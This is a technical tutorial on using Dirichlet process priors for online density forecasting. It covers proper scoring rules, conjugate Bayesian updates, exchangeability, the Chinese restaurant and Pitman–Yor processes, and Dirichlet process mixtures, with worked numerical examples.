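# Dirichlet process priors for online density forecasting

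## What does an online density forecaster do, and how is it scored?

An online density forecaster predicts a sequence of quantities, such as electricity demand, wind speed or daily share returns, one at a time. At each step, it states a probability distribution for the next value, observes the value and revises the distribution. A Dirichlet process prior is one way to do the revising. It is a Bayesian method that lets the shape of the forecast grow more complicated as data accumulate. Judging it against simpler methods requires a precise account of the task, some measures of a good forecast and a few facts about Bayesian updating.

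### The loop

An online density forecaster sees observations x₁, x₂, … one at a time. After n of them, it issues a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution for the next observation, with density p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). When xₙ₊₁ arrives, the forecaster records a score, updates, and repeats. Philip Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) set out the study of forecasts made and judged in this order as the prequential approach, a name that combines "predictive" and "sequential".

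The forecaster must commit to a distribution before seeing each value. The assessment may then use only the forecasts issued and the outcomes that occurred, so it doesn't matter whether anyone believes the model behind the forecasts. Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* compares this prequential approach with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and predicts it from the rest. In both, no observation helps to forecast itself. In the prequential approach, later observations also never help to forecast earlier ones. A model that overfits forecasts badly at the next step, so no separate penalty for complexity is necessary.

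A density forecast can support decisions that a single best guess cannot. Suppose a machine part lasts about 10 hours if one factory made it and about 50 hours if another did, and the two factories supply equal numbers. The guess that minimizes expected squared error is 30 hours, but almost no part lasts 30 hours. An engineer deciding when to replace the part needs the probability that it fails before hour 12, which can be computed from the density but not from that guess. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, cite the general argument that the future is uncertain and decisions improve when forecasters quantify that uncertainty.

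### Scores for a density

A score is a number computed from the forecast and the outcome. Here, lower scores are better. The main requirement is that the score be proper, meaning that a forecaster who believes the next value follows a distribution Q minimises the expected score by reporting Q. If no other report does equally well, the score is strictly proper.

Plausible scores can fail this test. One example is the density that the forecaster gave to the outcome, with higher scores being better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows the problem with this score. If the true density is standard normal, a forecaster who reports this density scores 0.28 on average, while one who reports a flat density between −0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.38, although more than half the outcomes fall outside that interval.

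Taking the logarithm repairs the fault. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the density the forecaster gave to what happened,

log loss = −ln p(x),

in units called nats. It is strictly proper, and it depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome. Consider two forecasters who each issue the same distribution twice. One uses a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the other a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The outcomes are 0.5 and then 3.

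| Forecast | Log loss at 0.5 | Log loss at 3 | Total log loss | Total CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 1.04 | 5.42 | 6.46 | 2.77 |
| Standard deviation 2 | 1.64 | 2.74 | 4.38 | 2.51 |

The narrow forecast's loss is 0.60 nats lower in the first round and 2.68 nats higher in the second. A density of zero at the outcome would give an infinite loss, which no later success could offset. Log loss can also be negative, because densities can exceed one. Its level depends on the units of measurement, so recording the same data in metres instead of centimetres lowers every forecaster's loss by ln 100 per observation. Only differences in loss between forecasters on the same data are therefore meaningful.

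The last column holds the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It is the integral over all y of the squared difference between F(y), the forecast probability of a value no greater than y, and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome x. An equivalent form is E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The score is in the units of the data, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast puts all its probability on one point. It also doesn't require a density. That helped in *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (2026), where the forecast curve was fixed only up to a constant, so the CRPS could be computed but log loss could not.

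Different forecasts can be best under log loss and under the CRPS. For a normal forecast, log loss grows with the square of a large miss, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to it. Gneiting and Raftery studied 16,015 normal forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each centred on the mean of five weather-model runs. They set the standard deviation to a multiple of the spread of the five runs and looked for the multiple that scored best. It was 2.41 under log loss and 1.62 under the CRPS, most likely because log loss penalises a few large misses so heavily. The improper score described above gave 0.05, which makes the forecasts far too confident. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice between them has to depend on the application.

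Neither score directly shows what is wrong with a bad forecast, so forecasters also use the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the value F(x) of the forecast's cumulative distribution function at the outcome x. In the example above, the outcome 3 has a PIT value of 0.999 under the narrow forecast and 0.93 under the wide one. Dawid notes that if each forecast is the true conditional distribution of the next value, the PIT values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever process generates the data. A forecaster whose PIT values are uniform is called calibrated. The usual check is a histogram of the PIT values. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a hump in the middle means that the forecasts are too wide, and a U shape means that they are too narrow.

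Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster good. In an example from Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, each outcome is normal with variance 1, and its mean is drawn from a standard normal. One forecaster knows the mean each time, while another does not and always issues a normal density with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated, but the informed forecaster's expected log loss is lower by ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, per observation. Gneiting and Ranjan state the aim as the sharpest forecast subject to calibration, and log loss accounts for both sharpness and calibration.

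### Cumulative loss, marginal likelihood and regret

Log loss has a further property that makes it the natural score for Bayesian forecasters. By the chain rule of probability, any joint density factors into one-step forecasts:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum, and the sum is the forecaster's cumulative log loss. Now let the forecaster be Bayesian, with a model f(x | θ), an unknown parameter θ and a prior distribution for θ. At each step the forecaster averages f(x | θ) over the posterior, which is the distribution of θ given the data so far. The left-hand side is then the marginal likelihood, the probability density of all the data after averaging over the prior. Hence

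cumulative log loss = −ln (marginal likelihood).

Gneiting and Raftery credit Dawid's 1984 paper with this predictive reading of the marginal likelihood. Reversing the sign of the same quantity gives the log predictive likelihood, for which higher is better. One can also sum other proper scores along the sequence, as *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) does, but the total then generally depends on the order of the data. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2019) prove that log loss is the only proper score whose total does not depend on the order, for Bayesian models that treat the order as uninformative.

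The identity also exposes a weakness, because the first few terms of the sum come from forecasts made with little data and so mostly measure the prior. Fong and Holmes generated 100 observations from a straight line with noise and compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic. With a moderate prior on the coefficients, the log marginal likelihood correctly favoured the line over the constant, −156.26 against −158.82. With a very vague prior (variance 10,000), the line's figure fell to −160.81 and the constant won. When they used a tenth of the data as a warm-up and scored only the rest, the line won under the vague prior as well, by 2.9 nats after rescaling to the full sample. The same distortion can affect any comparison in which one forecaster starts from a vaguer prior than the other, and the usual remedy is a warm-up period before scoring.

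Regret is a forecaster's cumulative log loss minus that of a specified rival on the same data, so it is negative when the forecaster does better than the rival. In the table, the narrow forecaster's regret against the wide one is 6.46 − 4.38 = 2.08 nats. Since e^2.08 is about 8, the wide forecaster gave the pair of outcomes a joint density about eight times as high. Regret is always a log likelihood ratio, and between two Bayesian forecasters it is the log of the Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of evidence for one model over another.

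### Two updates in closed form

For most models the posterior has no simple formula. It has one when the prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior, so updating only changes a few parameters. Two conjugate cases are enough for what follows.

In the first, each observation falls into one of m categories with unknown probabilities θ₁, …, θₘ. The forecaster gives these a Dirichlet prior, whose density is proportional to the product of the terms θᵢ^(αᵢ − 1), with every αᵢ positive. Suppose category i has occurred nᵢ times in n observations. The probability of that record is the product of the terms θᵢ^(nᵢ), and multiplying it by the prior leaves a product of terms θᵢ^(nᵢ + αᵢ − 1). This is again a Dirichlet density, with nᵢ added to each αᵢ. Its mean gives the forecast:

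P(next observation is in category i) = (nᵢ + αᵢ) / (n + α₀), where α₀ = α₁ + … + αₘ.

This is the add-alpha rule, and the αᵢ act as imaginary observations made before the real ones. With three categories A, B and C and every αᵢ equal to 1, the sequence A, A, B, A receives the probabilities 1/3, 2/4, 1/5 and 3/6. Their product is 1/60, so the cumulative log loss is ln 60, or 4.09 nats. The next forecast is 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C, which has not occurred yet. The forecast is also a weighted average of the observed frequency nᵢ/n, with weight n/(n + α₀), and the prior guess αᵢ/α₀, with weight α₀/(n + α₀).

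Because this forecaster has to learn the probabilities, its expected cumulative log loss exceeds the entropy of the source. The excess is its expected regret against a forecaster that knows the true probabilities. *Predictive Self-Entropy in Dirichlet Universal Coding* (Schürmann, 2026) gives this regret as (m − 1)/2 × ln n plus a term that stays bounded, for any αᵢ. For 1,000 throws of a six-sided die, the growing term is about 17 nats, or 0.017 per throw.

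The other case concerns real numbers. Each observation is normal with unknown mean θ and known variance σ², and the prior for θ is normal with mean μ₀ and variance τ₀². After n observations the posterior is normal, with variance τₙ² and mean μₙ given by

1/τₙ² = 1/τ₀² + n/σ²,

μₙ = τₙ² × (μ₀/τ₀² + (x₁ + … + xₙ)/σ²).

The forecast for the next observation is normal with mean μₙ and variance σ² + τₙ², the second term being what remains unknown about θ. The forecaster need not keep the old data, because each new observation moves the mean by a fraction of the forecast error:

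μₙ = μₙ₋₁ + w (xₙ − μₙ₋₁), with w = τₙ₋₁² / (τₙ₋₁² + σ²).

The prior here counts as much as σ²/τ₀² observations, a ratio that plays the same role as α₀ in the add-alpha rule. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2022) uses an example with μ₀ = 0 and σ² = τ₀² = 1, so the prior counts as one observation. After ten simulated values with true mean 2, the posterior mean is 1.84 and the variance of the next forecast is 1 + 1/11, or about 1.09.

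More data shrink τₙ² towards zero but never change the shape of the forecast. If the lifetimes of the machine parts are normal around 10 or 50 hours, with a standard deviation of 2, this model's forecast settles on a narrow curve around 30 hours. Its regret against a forecaster who knows the two groups then grows by roughly 49 nats per part.

### Exchangeability

Under both updates, the joint probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of the observations, a property called exchangeability. In the category example, any order of three As and one B has probability 1/60, because changing the order only rearranges the numerators 1, 2, 3 and 1 over the denominators 3, 4, 5 and 6. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability describes the forecaster's information, not a physical mechanism. The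 forecaster judges that the order is uninformative. Exchangeability does not imply independence. If the forecaster treated the observations as independent, past observations would not change the next forecast.

Bruno de Finetti's theorem connects this judgement to Bayesian updating. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, its probabilities are the same as if a distribution F had been drawn at random from some prior and every observation then drawn independently from F. The prior is unique, and the observed frequencies converge to F. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that de Finetti's 1929 proof covered only sequences of zeros and ones; later work extended it to general observations. The theorem can fail for finite sequences. Two draws without replacement from an urn with one white and one black ball are exchangeable, but no mixture of independent draws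 from a common distribution rules out a repeated colour. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) concludes that coherent prediction of an exchangeable sequence is equivalent to Bayesian updating on an unknown distribution.

A forecaster may also write down one-step forecasts directly, without stating a prior. Any such rule fixes a joint distribution for the whole sequence. Fortini and Petrone give two conditions for that distribution to be exchangeable. At every stage, the forecast must not depend on the order of the past observations, and the joint forecast for the next two observations must stay the same when they are swapped. The add-alpha rule meets both conditions.

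An exchangeable forecaster gives an observation from a thousand steps ago the same weight as the latest one, which is a disadvantage when the source of the data changes. When the source is stable, we still have to choose a prior on F. The add-alpha rule restricts F to a fixed list of categories, and the normal update restricts it to a single bell curve of known width. The Dirichlet process is a prior on F that makes neither restriction.

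## How does a Dirichlet process turn past observations into the next forecast?

A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution over probability distributions. A forecaster who uses one as the prior on an unknown distribution F can update it exactly, and the update gives a one-line forecasting rule. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, Ferguson (1973) required such a prior to have large support, so that it rules out few distributions in advance, and a posterior that statisticians can work out. He remarked that meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. According to Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang (2026), in *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough*, de Finetti had laid out the Bayesian treatment of an unknown distribution in the 1930s, and the obstacle until Ferguson's paper was the lack of a tractable prior.

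### Ferguson's definition

Ferguson defined the process through finite divisions of the sample space, which is the set of all values an observation can take. Pick any finite list of regions B₁, …, Bₖ that cover the space without overlapping. Because F is random, its probabilities for these regions, F(B₁), …, F(Bₖ), are random too, and they sum to one. F follows a Dirichlet process (DP) with concentration parameter α and base distribution G₀ if, for every such list,

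(F(B₁), …, F(Bₖ)) ~ Dirichlet(αG₀(B₁), …, αG₀(Bₖ)).

Suppose the base distribution G₀ for the lifetimes of machine parts is uniform between 0 and 100 hours, and α = 2. The intervals before and after hour 50 each have probability 0.5 under G₀, so both Dirichlet parameters are 1, and the share of parts that fail before hour 50 is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. With α = 200, both parameters are 100 and the share is likely to be close to one half, with a standard deviation of 0.035 instead of 0.29. In general, F(B) has mean G₀(B) and variance G₀(B)(1 − G₀(B))/(α + 1). G₀ is therefore the prior guess at F, and α controls how far F is likely to lie from it.

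The definition covers every division of the space at once, so the resulting distributions have to agree with one another. If the forecaster cuts the same range into four quarters, with α = 2, each quarter has parameter 0.5. The sum of the two lower quarters' probabilities must have the same distribution as the probability of the lower half. It does, because a Dirichlet vector is a set of independent gamma variables divided by their sum, and adding two independent gamma variables on the same scale gives another gamma variable whose shape parameter is the sum of theirs. Merging two regions therefore adds their parameters, here 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Ferguson used this property to prove that the process exists.

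The prior has large support, meaning it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of any distribution that stays within the range of G₀. But if G₀(B) = 0 for some set B, then F(B) = 0 with certainty, so a forecaster whose base distribution stops at 100 hours gives zero probability to a part lasting 120 hours. Under log loss, one such part makes the forecaster's total loss infinite, so an online forecaster should choose a base distribution that covers every value that could occur.

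### From the prior to the forecast

Ferguson's main theorem is that the process is conjugate. Suppose F follows a DP and x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from F. Given the draws, F again follows a DP, in which the product αG₀ has become

αG₀ + δ(x₁) + … + δ(xₙ),

where δ(x) is a point mass, a distribution with all its probability on the single value x.

Most of the proof is the add-alpha argument for categories. For a fixed list of regions, suppose the first observation, x₁, falls in B₂. Given F, this had probability F(B₂), so the usual Dirichlet update adds one to the parameter of B₂ and leaves the others unchanged. The same holds for every list of regions, however fine, and the only way to add one to whichever region contains x₁ is to add a unit of mass at x₁ itself. This argument uses only the region containing x₁, but the forecaster sees the exact value of x₁. Ferguson justified the update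 for exact values by averaging the proposed posterior over all values of x₁ in an arbitrary set and checking that the result is the correct joint probability. Repeating the update for all n observations gives the theorem.

The forecast for the next observation is the posterior mean of F. The mean of a DP is its parameter divided by its total mass, which is now α + n. Hence

xₙ₊₁ given x₁, …, xₙ ~ (αG₀ + δ(x₁) + … + δ(xₙ)) / (α + n).

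For any region B, the forecast probability is αG₀(B) plus the number of past values in B, all divided by α + n. Suppose that, under the uniform prior guess with α = 2, three of the first eight parts failed before hour 12. The prior probability of such a failure is 0.12, and the observed frequency is 3/8, or 0.375. The forecast probability that the ninth part fails before hour 12 is (2 × 0.12 + 3)/10 = 0.324.

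After n observations, the forecast is a weighted average of the prior guess, with weight α/(α + n), and the empirical distribution, with weight n/(α + n). The empirical distribution gives each past observation probability 1/n. Ferguson interpreted α as the strength of faith in the prior guess, measured in observations. As α tends to zero, the forecast approaches the empirical distribution. If the data are independent draws from a single distribution, then as n grows with α fixed, the forecast's cumulative distribution function converges to that of the true distribution, whatever it is.

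The mean of this forecast is (αμ₀ + x₁ + … + xₙ)/(α + n), where μ₀ is the mean of G₀. The normal model with known variance gives the same mean if its ratio σ²/τ₀² equals α, but the two forecasts have quite different shapes. For the machine parts from two factories, the DP forecaster eventually puts almost all the probability near 10 and 50 hours, not near 30.

### An urn and a restaurant

Blackwell and MacQueen (1973), in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*, started from the forecasting rule and worked back to the prior. In a Pólya urn, someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another ball of the same colour. With finitely many colours, the draws follow the add-alpha rule. Blackwell and MacQueen allowed a continuum of colours, with a total starting weight of α distributed according to G₀. They proved that the proportions in the urn converge to a discrete distribution,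 that this limit varies from run to run and follows a DP, and that the draws are independent given the limit. A forecaster who applies the rule therefore makes the same forecasts as one who puts a DP prior on F.

Now suppose G₀ is continuous, so that two separate draws from it never coincide. Two observations can be equal only if one repeats the other, and equal observations form a cluster. The Chinese restaurant process describes the clusters without their values. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time. Once n of them are sitting down, the next customer

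- joins table k, where nₖ people already sit, with probability nₖ/(α + n);
- takes an empty table with probability α/(α + n).

The customers are observations and the tables are clusters. The first customer at each table draws a value from G₀, and everyone who sits there later shares it.

If α = 2 and the first eight observations form clusters of 5, 2 and 1, the denominator is 10. The next observation joins these clusters with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively, and starts a new one with probability 0.2. If it joins the largest cluster, the denominator rises to 11 and the probabilities become 0.55, 0.18 and 0.09, with 0.18 for a new cluster. Large clusters tend to attract more members, and the chance of a new cluster falls with each observation.

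Zabell, in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, traces the idea to the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who in 1838 asked how to allow for kinds of outcome that nobody had yet seen. He added one extra category, "new species not yet observed", with the weight of a single observation. When no kinds are known at the start, this rule is the restaurant process with α = 1. De Morgan did not justify it. Lester Dubins and Jim Pitman devised the restaurant story at Berkeley, and it circulated informally until David Aldous described it in print in 1985.

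A justification that Zabell credits to the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman starts from an ordinary Dirichlet prior on m categories, each with parameter α/m. A category that has occurred nₖ times then has probability (nₖ + α/m)/(α + n), and if K categories have occurred, the unseen ones together have probability (m − K)(α/m)/(α + n). As m grows, these become nₖ/(α + n) and α/(α + n). The values are already close to these limits at m = 1,000, where the clusters above have probabilities 0.5002, 0.2002 and 0.1002, and something new has probability 0.1994.

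### The probability of a whole partition

A partition is a division of the observations so far into clusters. Its probability under the restaurant process is a product of one-step probabilities. The i-th observation always contributes the denominator α + i − 1. Each cluster contributes α to the numerator when it begins, then 1, 2 and so on up to nₖ − 1 as further members join. With K clusters in all,

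P(partition) = α^K × (product over clusters of (nₖ − 1)!) / [α(α + 1) … (α + n − 1)].

For clusters of 5, 2 and 1 with α = 2, the numerator is 2³ × 4! × 1! × 0! = 192 and the denominator is 2 × 3 × … × 9 = 362,880, so the probability is 1/1,890. By the chain rule, a forecaster who predicted only each observation's cluster would have a cumulative log loss of ln 1,890, or 7.54 nats.

The formula depends on the sizes of the clusters but not on when their members arrived, so order does not matter. With α = 2, the probability that the second of three observations joins the first and the third starts a new cluster is 1 × 1/3 × 2/4. The probability that the second starts a new cluster and the third joins the first is 1 × 2/3 × 1/4. Both equal 1/6 because the same numerators appear in a different order. The values don't introduce any dependence on order either, since each cluster contributes one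 density factor from G₀. The sequence is therefore exchangeable, and any two observations, however far apart, share a cluster with the same probability as the first two, 1/(α + 1).

Antoniak (1974), in *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems*, counted the partitions that share a set of sizes. Eight observations can form clusters of 5, 2 and 1 in 168 ways, so the chance of seeing those sizes in any arrangement is 168/1,890, or 0.089. The geneticist Warren Ewens had found the same formula in 1972 while studying how many variants of a gene turn up in a sample.

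### How the number of clusters grows

The i-th observation starts a new cluster with probability α/(α + i − 1), whatever happened before it. The expected number of clusters after n observations is the sum of these probabilities:

E(K) = α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + n − 1).

With α = 1 this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is 5.2 at n = 100 and 7.5 at n = 1,000.

| α | Expected clusters, n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
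|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 27.0 | 38.5 |

Antoniak approximates the expected number of clusters after n observations as α ln((n + α)/α). For α = 1 and n = 1,000 this gives 6.9, slightly below the exact value. Growth is logarithmic, so a tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3α clusters. The number keeps rising, but new clusters become rare. With α = 1, the forecaster expects only about two between the thousandth and ten-thousandth observations.

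The new-cluster events are also independent, so the standard deviation of the number of clusters is easy to compute. It is 2.4 for α = 1 and n = 1,000. A forecaster can use such figures to choose α, based on how many distinct groups are plausible in a sample of a given size.

### The only linear rule

Lijoi and colleagues cite a theorem that Regazzini proved in 1978 and Lo in 1991. If the sequence is exchangeable, and every forecast is a weighted average of a prior guess and the empirical distribution with weights that depend only on n, then the prior must be a Dirichlet process. Exchangeability therefore determines the weights, so the weight on the prior guess must be α/(α + n) rather than, say, a fixed 10%.

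The reason is short when G₀ is continuous. Let wₙ be the weight on the prior guess after n observations, and consider a cluster with nₖ members. In one continuation the next observation joins this cluster and the one after it is new. In the other, the new value comes first and the old one second. An exchangeable forecaster must give both the same probability, so

(1 − wₙ)(nₖ/n) × wₙ₊₁ = wₙ × (1 − wₙ₊₁) nₖ/(n + 1).

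The size nₖ cancels, and rearranging shows that n wₙ/(1 − wₙ) is the same for every n. Calling this value α gives wₙ = α/(α + n). A forecaster who gives the prior guess half the weight after one observation has α = 1, and must give it a weight of 1/101 after a hundred. Because the weight must fall as n grows, the fixed 10% is incompatible with exchangeability.

Under a Dirichlet process prior, the forecaster chooses only the base measure G₀ and the concentration parameter α. Giving recent observations more weight requires dropping the assumption that observations are exchangeable.

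### The chance of something new

This simplicity has a drawback, because the chance of a new value depends only on n and α. Suppose α = 2 and eight observations have arrived. The DP forecaster gives the next one a 0.2 chance of being new whether those eight were all identical or all different. Most people would think a new value more likely in the second case. De Blasi, Favaro and colleagues (2015), in *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?*, proved that only the DP has this property among discrete random distributions whose locations are drawn independently from a continuous G₀ and whose weights are independent of the locations. They consider the property too restrictive on conceptual grounds, but accept that the DP has performed well in several applications.

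Zabell makes a related objection with a die. Someone is sure that one face is more likely than the rest and that the other five are equally likely, but does not know which face is favoured. In 100 throws, face one comes up 20 times and every other face 16 times. Face one is evidently the favoured face, with probability about 0.2. Suppose instead that face one comes up 20 times, face two 40 times, and the others 10, 15, 10 and 5 times. Face two is now evidently the favoured face, and the best estimate for face one is the average over the five ordinary faces, 60/500 or 0.12. A rule that uses only a category's own count gives face one the same probability in both cases. The restaurant process has the same limitation, since the chance of joining a cluster depends only on its size and on n.

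The Pitman–Yor process relaxes the first restriction with one more parameter, a discount d between 0 and 1. The next observation joins cluster k with probability (nₖ − d)/(α + n) and starts a new one with probability (α + dK)/(α + n), where K is the number of clusters so far. The discount moves d from each existing cluster's weight to the weight of a new cluster. Setting d = 0 gives the DP. With α = 2, d = 0.5 and clusters of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05, with 0.35 for a new cluster. The chance of a new cluster would be 0.25 if all eight observations were identical and 0.6 if all eight were different. The sequence remains exchangeable.

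The number of clusters also grows much faster, like n^d instead of ln n. With α = 1 and d = 0.5, the expected count is about 21 at n = 100, 69 at n = 1,000 and 224 at n = 10,000. Lijoi and colleagues name language, networks and population genetics as fields where logarithmic growth can be too slow. Texts, for instance, keep producing new words.

A forecaster can also keep the DP and put a prior on α, so that the data inform how often to expect a new cluster. De Blasi and colleagues show that the chance of a new cluster then does depend on K. The partition formula implies that, after n observations in K clusters, the posterior for α is proportional to its prior times α^K/[α(α + 1) … (α + n − 1)]. This posterior does not depend on the cluster sizes, as Antoniak had noticed. Suppose α is either 0.5 or 5, with equal prior probability. After eight observations, the chance of a new cluster is 0.06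 if there is one cluster so far, 0.15 if there are three and 0.38 if there are eight.

Fixing α also implies a narrow prior on the number of clusters. De Blasi and colleagues considered 50 observations with an expected 25 clusters, which requires α = 19.2 under a DP. The number of clusters then has a standard deviation of only about 3.3. A Pitman–Yor process with α = 1 and d = 0.73 has the same expected count but a much flatter distribution, so it suits a forecaster who has little idea how many clusters to expect.

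### Stick-breaking and the trouble with ties

The forecaster never has to write down F to use the forecasting rule, but the form of F explains the rule's main defect. Suppose we draw x₁ from G₀ and then draw F from the posterior given x₁. Because G₀ is the forecaster's own prediction for x₁, an F drawn this way has the same distribution as one drawn directly from the prior. The posterior's base measure assigns mass 1 to x₁ and mass α to everything else, so the share of F at x₁ follows a Beta(1, α) distribution. The rest of F, rescaled to sum to one, is another draw from the original DP, so the same argument applies to it.

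The stick-breaking construction starts with a stick of length one, breaks off a random fraction, and assigns the length of that piece as the probability of a value drawn from G₀. It then breaks a random fraction off what is left, assigns that length to a new value drawn from G₀, and continues indefinitely. Each fraction averages 1/(1 + α), so with α = 2 the pieces average 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, and the first ten together average about 98% of the probability.

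Every F drawn this way is a list of weighted, isolated values, even when G₀ is a smooth curve. Ferguson recognised this drawback from the start. Suppose a statistician tests whether data on the interval from 0 to 1 are uniform, with a DP centred on the uniform distribution as the alternative. The optimal test rejects uniformity only if two observations are exactly equal, however unevenly the data are spread, so it really tests whether the source is discrete.

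Lifetimes recorded to many decimal places do not repeat, yet after 1,000 of them a DP forecaster with α = 1 gives probability 1,000/1,001 to the next one exactly repeating an earlier one. By the partition formula, its cumulative log loss on 1,000 distinct values exceeds that of a forecaster that always issues G₀ by ln(1,000!), about 5,900 nats.

An observation also does not make nearby values more likely. Antoniak pointed out that, after two observations, the forecast probability of any interval containing neither of them is its prior probability times α/(α + 2), even if the interval lies between them. If two parts fail at 10.0 and 10.5 hours, the forecast probability of a failure between 10.1 and 10.4 hours therefore falls. To forecast continuous quantities, the forecaster has to spread each point mass over nearby values, which a kernel does.

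## How does the rule become a forecast for continuous data?

A forecaster can still use the Dirichlet process for continuous data by applying it to hidden parameters instead of to the observations. Each cluster then contributes a smooth curve, and the forecast is a weighted sum of these curves.

### The missing density

The DP forecast on its own (the bare DP) has point masses and therefore no density function, so its log loss can't be computed in the ordinary way. The CRPS is still usable, but switching to it doesn't fix the more basic problem that the DP ignores distance. Under the prior, the probabilities of any two disjoint regions are negatively correlated, however close the regions are.

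One repair is to divide the range into bins and spread each bin's probability over its interior. *Greedy Empirical Bayes for Density Estimation*, a 2026 paper on Bayesian histograms, gives the resulting forecast in closed form. If x lies in bin A, which holds N past observations, then

p(x) = (αG₀(A) + N)/(α + n) × g₀(x | A),

where g₀(x | A) is the base density rescaled to integrate to one over the bin. Suppose G₀ is uniform from 0 to 100 hours, α = 2, and three of eight parts failed in the first 10 hours. The forecast density there is (0.2 + 3)/10 × 1/10 = 0.032 per hour, up from 0.01. But the density jumps at the edge of each bin, and a failure at 9.9 hours does nothing for the density at 10.1. A kernel has no such edges.

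### Mixing kernels over a Dirichlet process

Ferguson proposed mixtures of normal curves for this purpose in 1983, and Lo (1984), in *On a Class of Bayesian Nonparametric Estimates*, derived the Bayesian density estimate for a general kernel. The model, now called a DP mixture, has three layers:

- a mixing distribution G follows a DP with parameters α and G₀;
- each observation has its own hidden parameter θᵢ, drawn from G;
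- the observation xᵢ comes from the kernel k(x | θᵢ), for instance a normal curve centred at θᵢ.

G is discrete, so several observations can share the same θ, and those observations form a cluster. Their values still differ because the kernel adds spread. The density of the data is an infinite sum of kernels, weighted by the stick-breaking pieces.

The restaurant process now describes the clusters of hidden parameters. Suppose for the moment that the forecaster knows the partition, with K clusters of sizes n₁, …, n_K. The predictive density is

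p(x | partition, data) = α/(α + n) × p₀(x) + n₁/(α + n) × p₁(x) + … + n_K/(α + n) × p_K(x).

Here p₀ is the kernel averaged over G₀, which is the forecast for a member of a new cluster. Each pₖ is the kernel averaged over the posterior for that cluster's parameter, given only the observations in that cluster. With a normal kernel of known variance and a normal G₀, p₀ and each pₖ are the closed-form normal forecasts for data with a single unknown mean.

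The forecaster doesn't know the partition and must average over all of them:

p(x | data) = sum over partitions of P(partition | data) × p(x | partition, data).

A partition's posterior probability is proportional to its probability under the restaurant process times the product of its clusters' marginal likelihoods. *Many processors, little time* (2022) writes the sum in the same form, where each term multiplies a normal forecast by a restaurant probability.

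The update follows from Bayes' rule. When a new observation arrives, each partition with K clusters splits into K + 1 partitions, one for each cluster the observation could join and one in which it starts its own. The weight of each new partition is the weight of the partition it came from, times the restaurant probability of that choice, times the density the chosen cluster's curve gave to the observation. Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one.

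### Two observations worked in full

N(m, v) denotes a normal curve with mean m and variance v. In this example, the kernel is N(θ, 1), the base distribution is N(0, 9) and α = 1. Before any data arrive, the forecast is N(0, 10), because the variance of θ adds to the kernel's variance.

The first observation is x₁ = 0. Its cluster's parameter now has posterior mean 0 and variance 1/(1/9 + 1) = 0.9, so a second member would come from N(0, 1.9). A member of a new cluster would come from N(0, 10). The restaurant process gives each possibility probability 1/2, and the forecast is

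p(x₂ | x₁) = ½ N(0, 1.9) + ½ N(0, 10).

The second observation is x₂ = 4. The narrow curve has density 0.0043 there and the wide one 0.0567, so the forecast density is their average, 0.0305, and the log loss is 3.49. A forecaster who was certain of a single cluster would have issued the narrow curve alone, with a log loss of 5.45. After this observation, the probability that the two observations share a cluster falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.0043/0.0305 ≈ 0.07.

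The third observation can join {0}, {4} or {0, 4}, or start a new cluster. If the first two observations are in separate clusters, which has probability 0.93, each of those clusters has weight 1/3. If they are together, their shared cluster has weight 2/3. A new cluster has weight 1/3 in both cases.

| Cluster joined by x₃ | Weight | Curve | Density at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | 0.310 | N(0, 1.9) | 0.004 |
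| {4} | 0.310 | N(3.6, 1.9) | 0.277 |
| {0, 4} | 0.047 | N(1.89, 1.47) | 0.073 |
| New | 0.333 | N(0, 10) | 0.057 |
| Whole forecast | 1 | | 0.110 |

The second observation raises the density at 4 from 0.0305 to 0.110. It also raises the density at nearby values. At 3, the density rises from 0.054 to 0.127, whereas the bare DP would have lowered it. The forecast doesn't yet have two separate peaks, which would need more data to become clear. Its density is 0.139 at 0 and 0.127 at 2.

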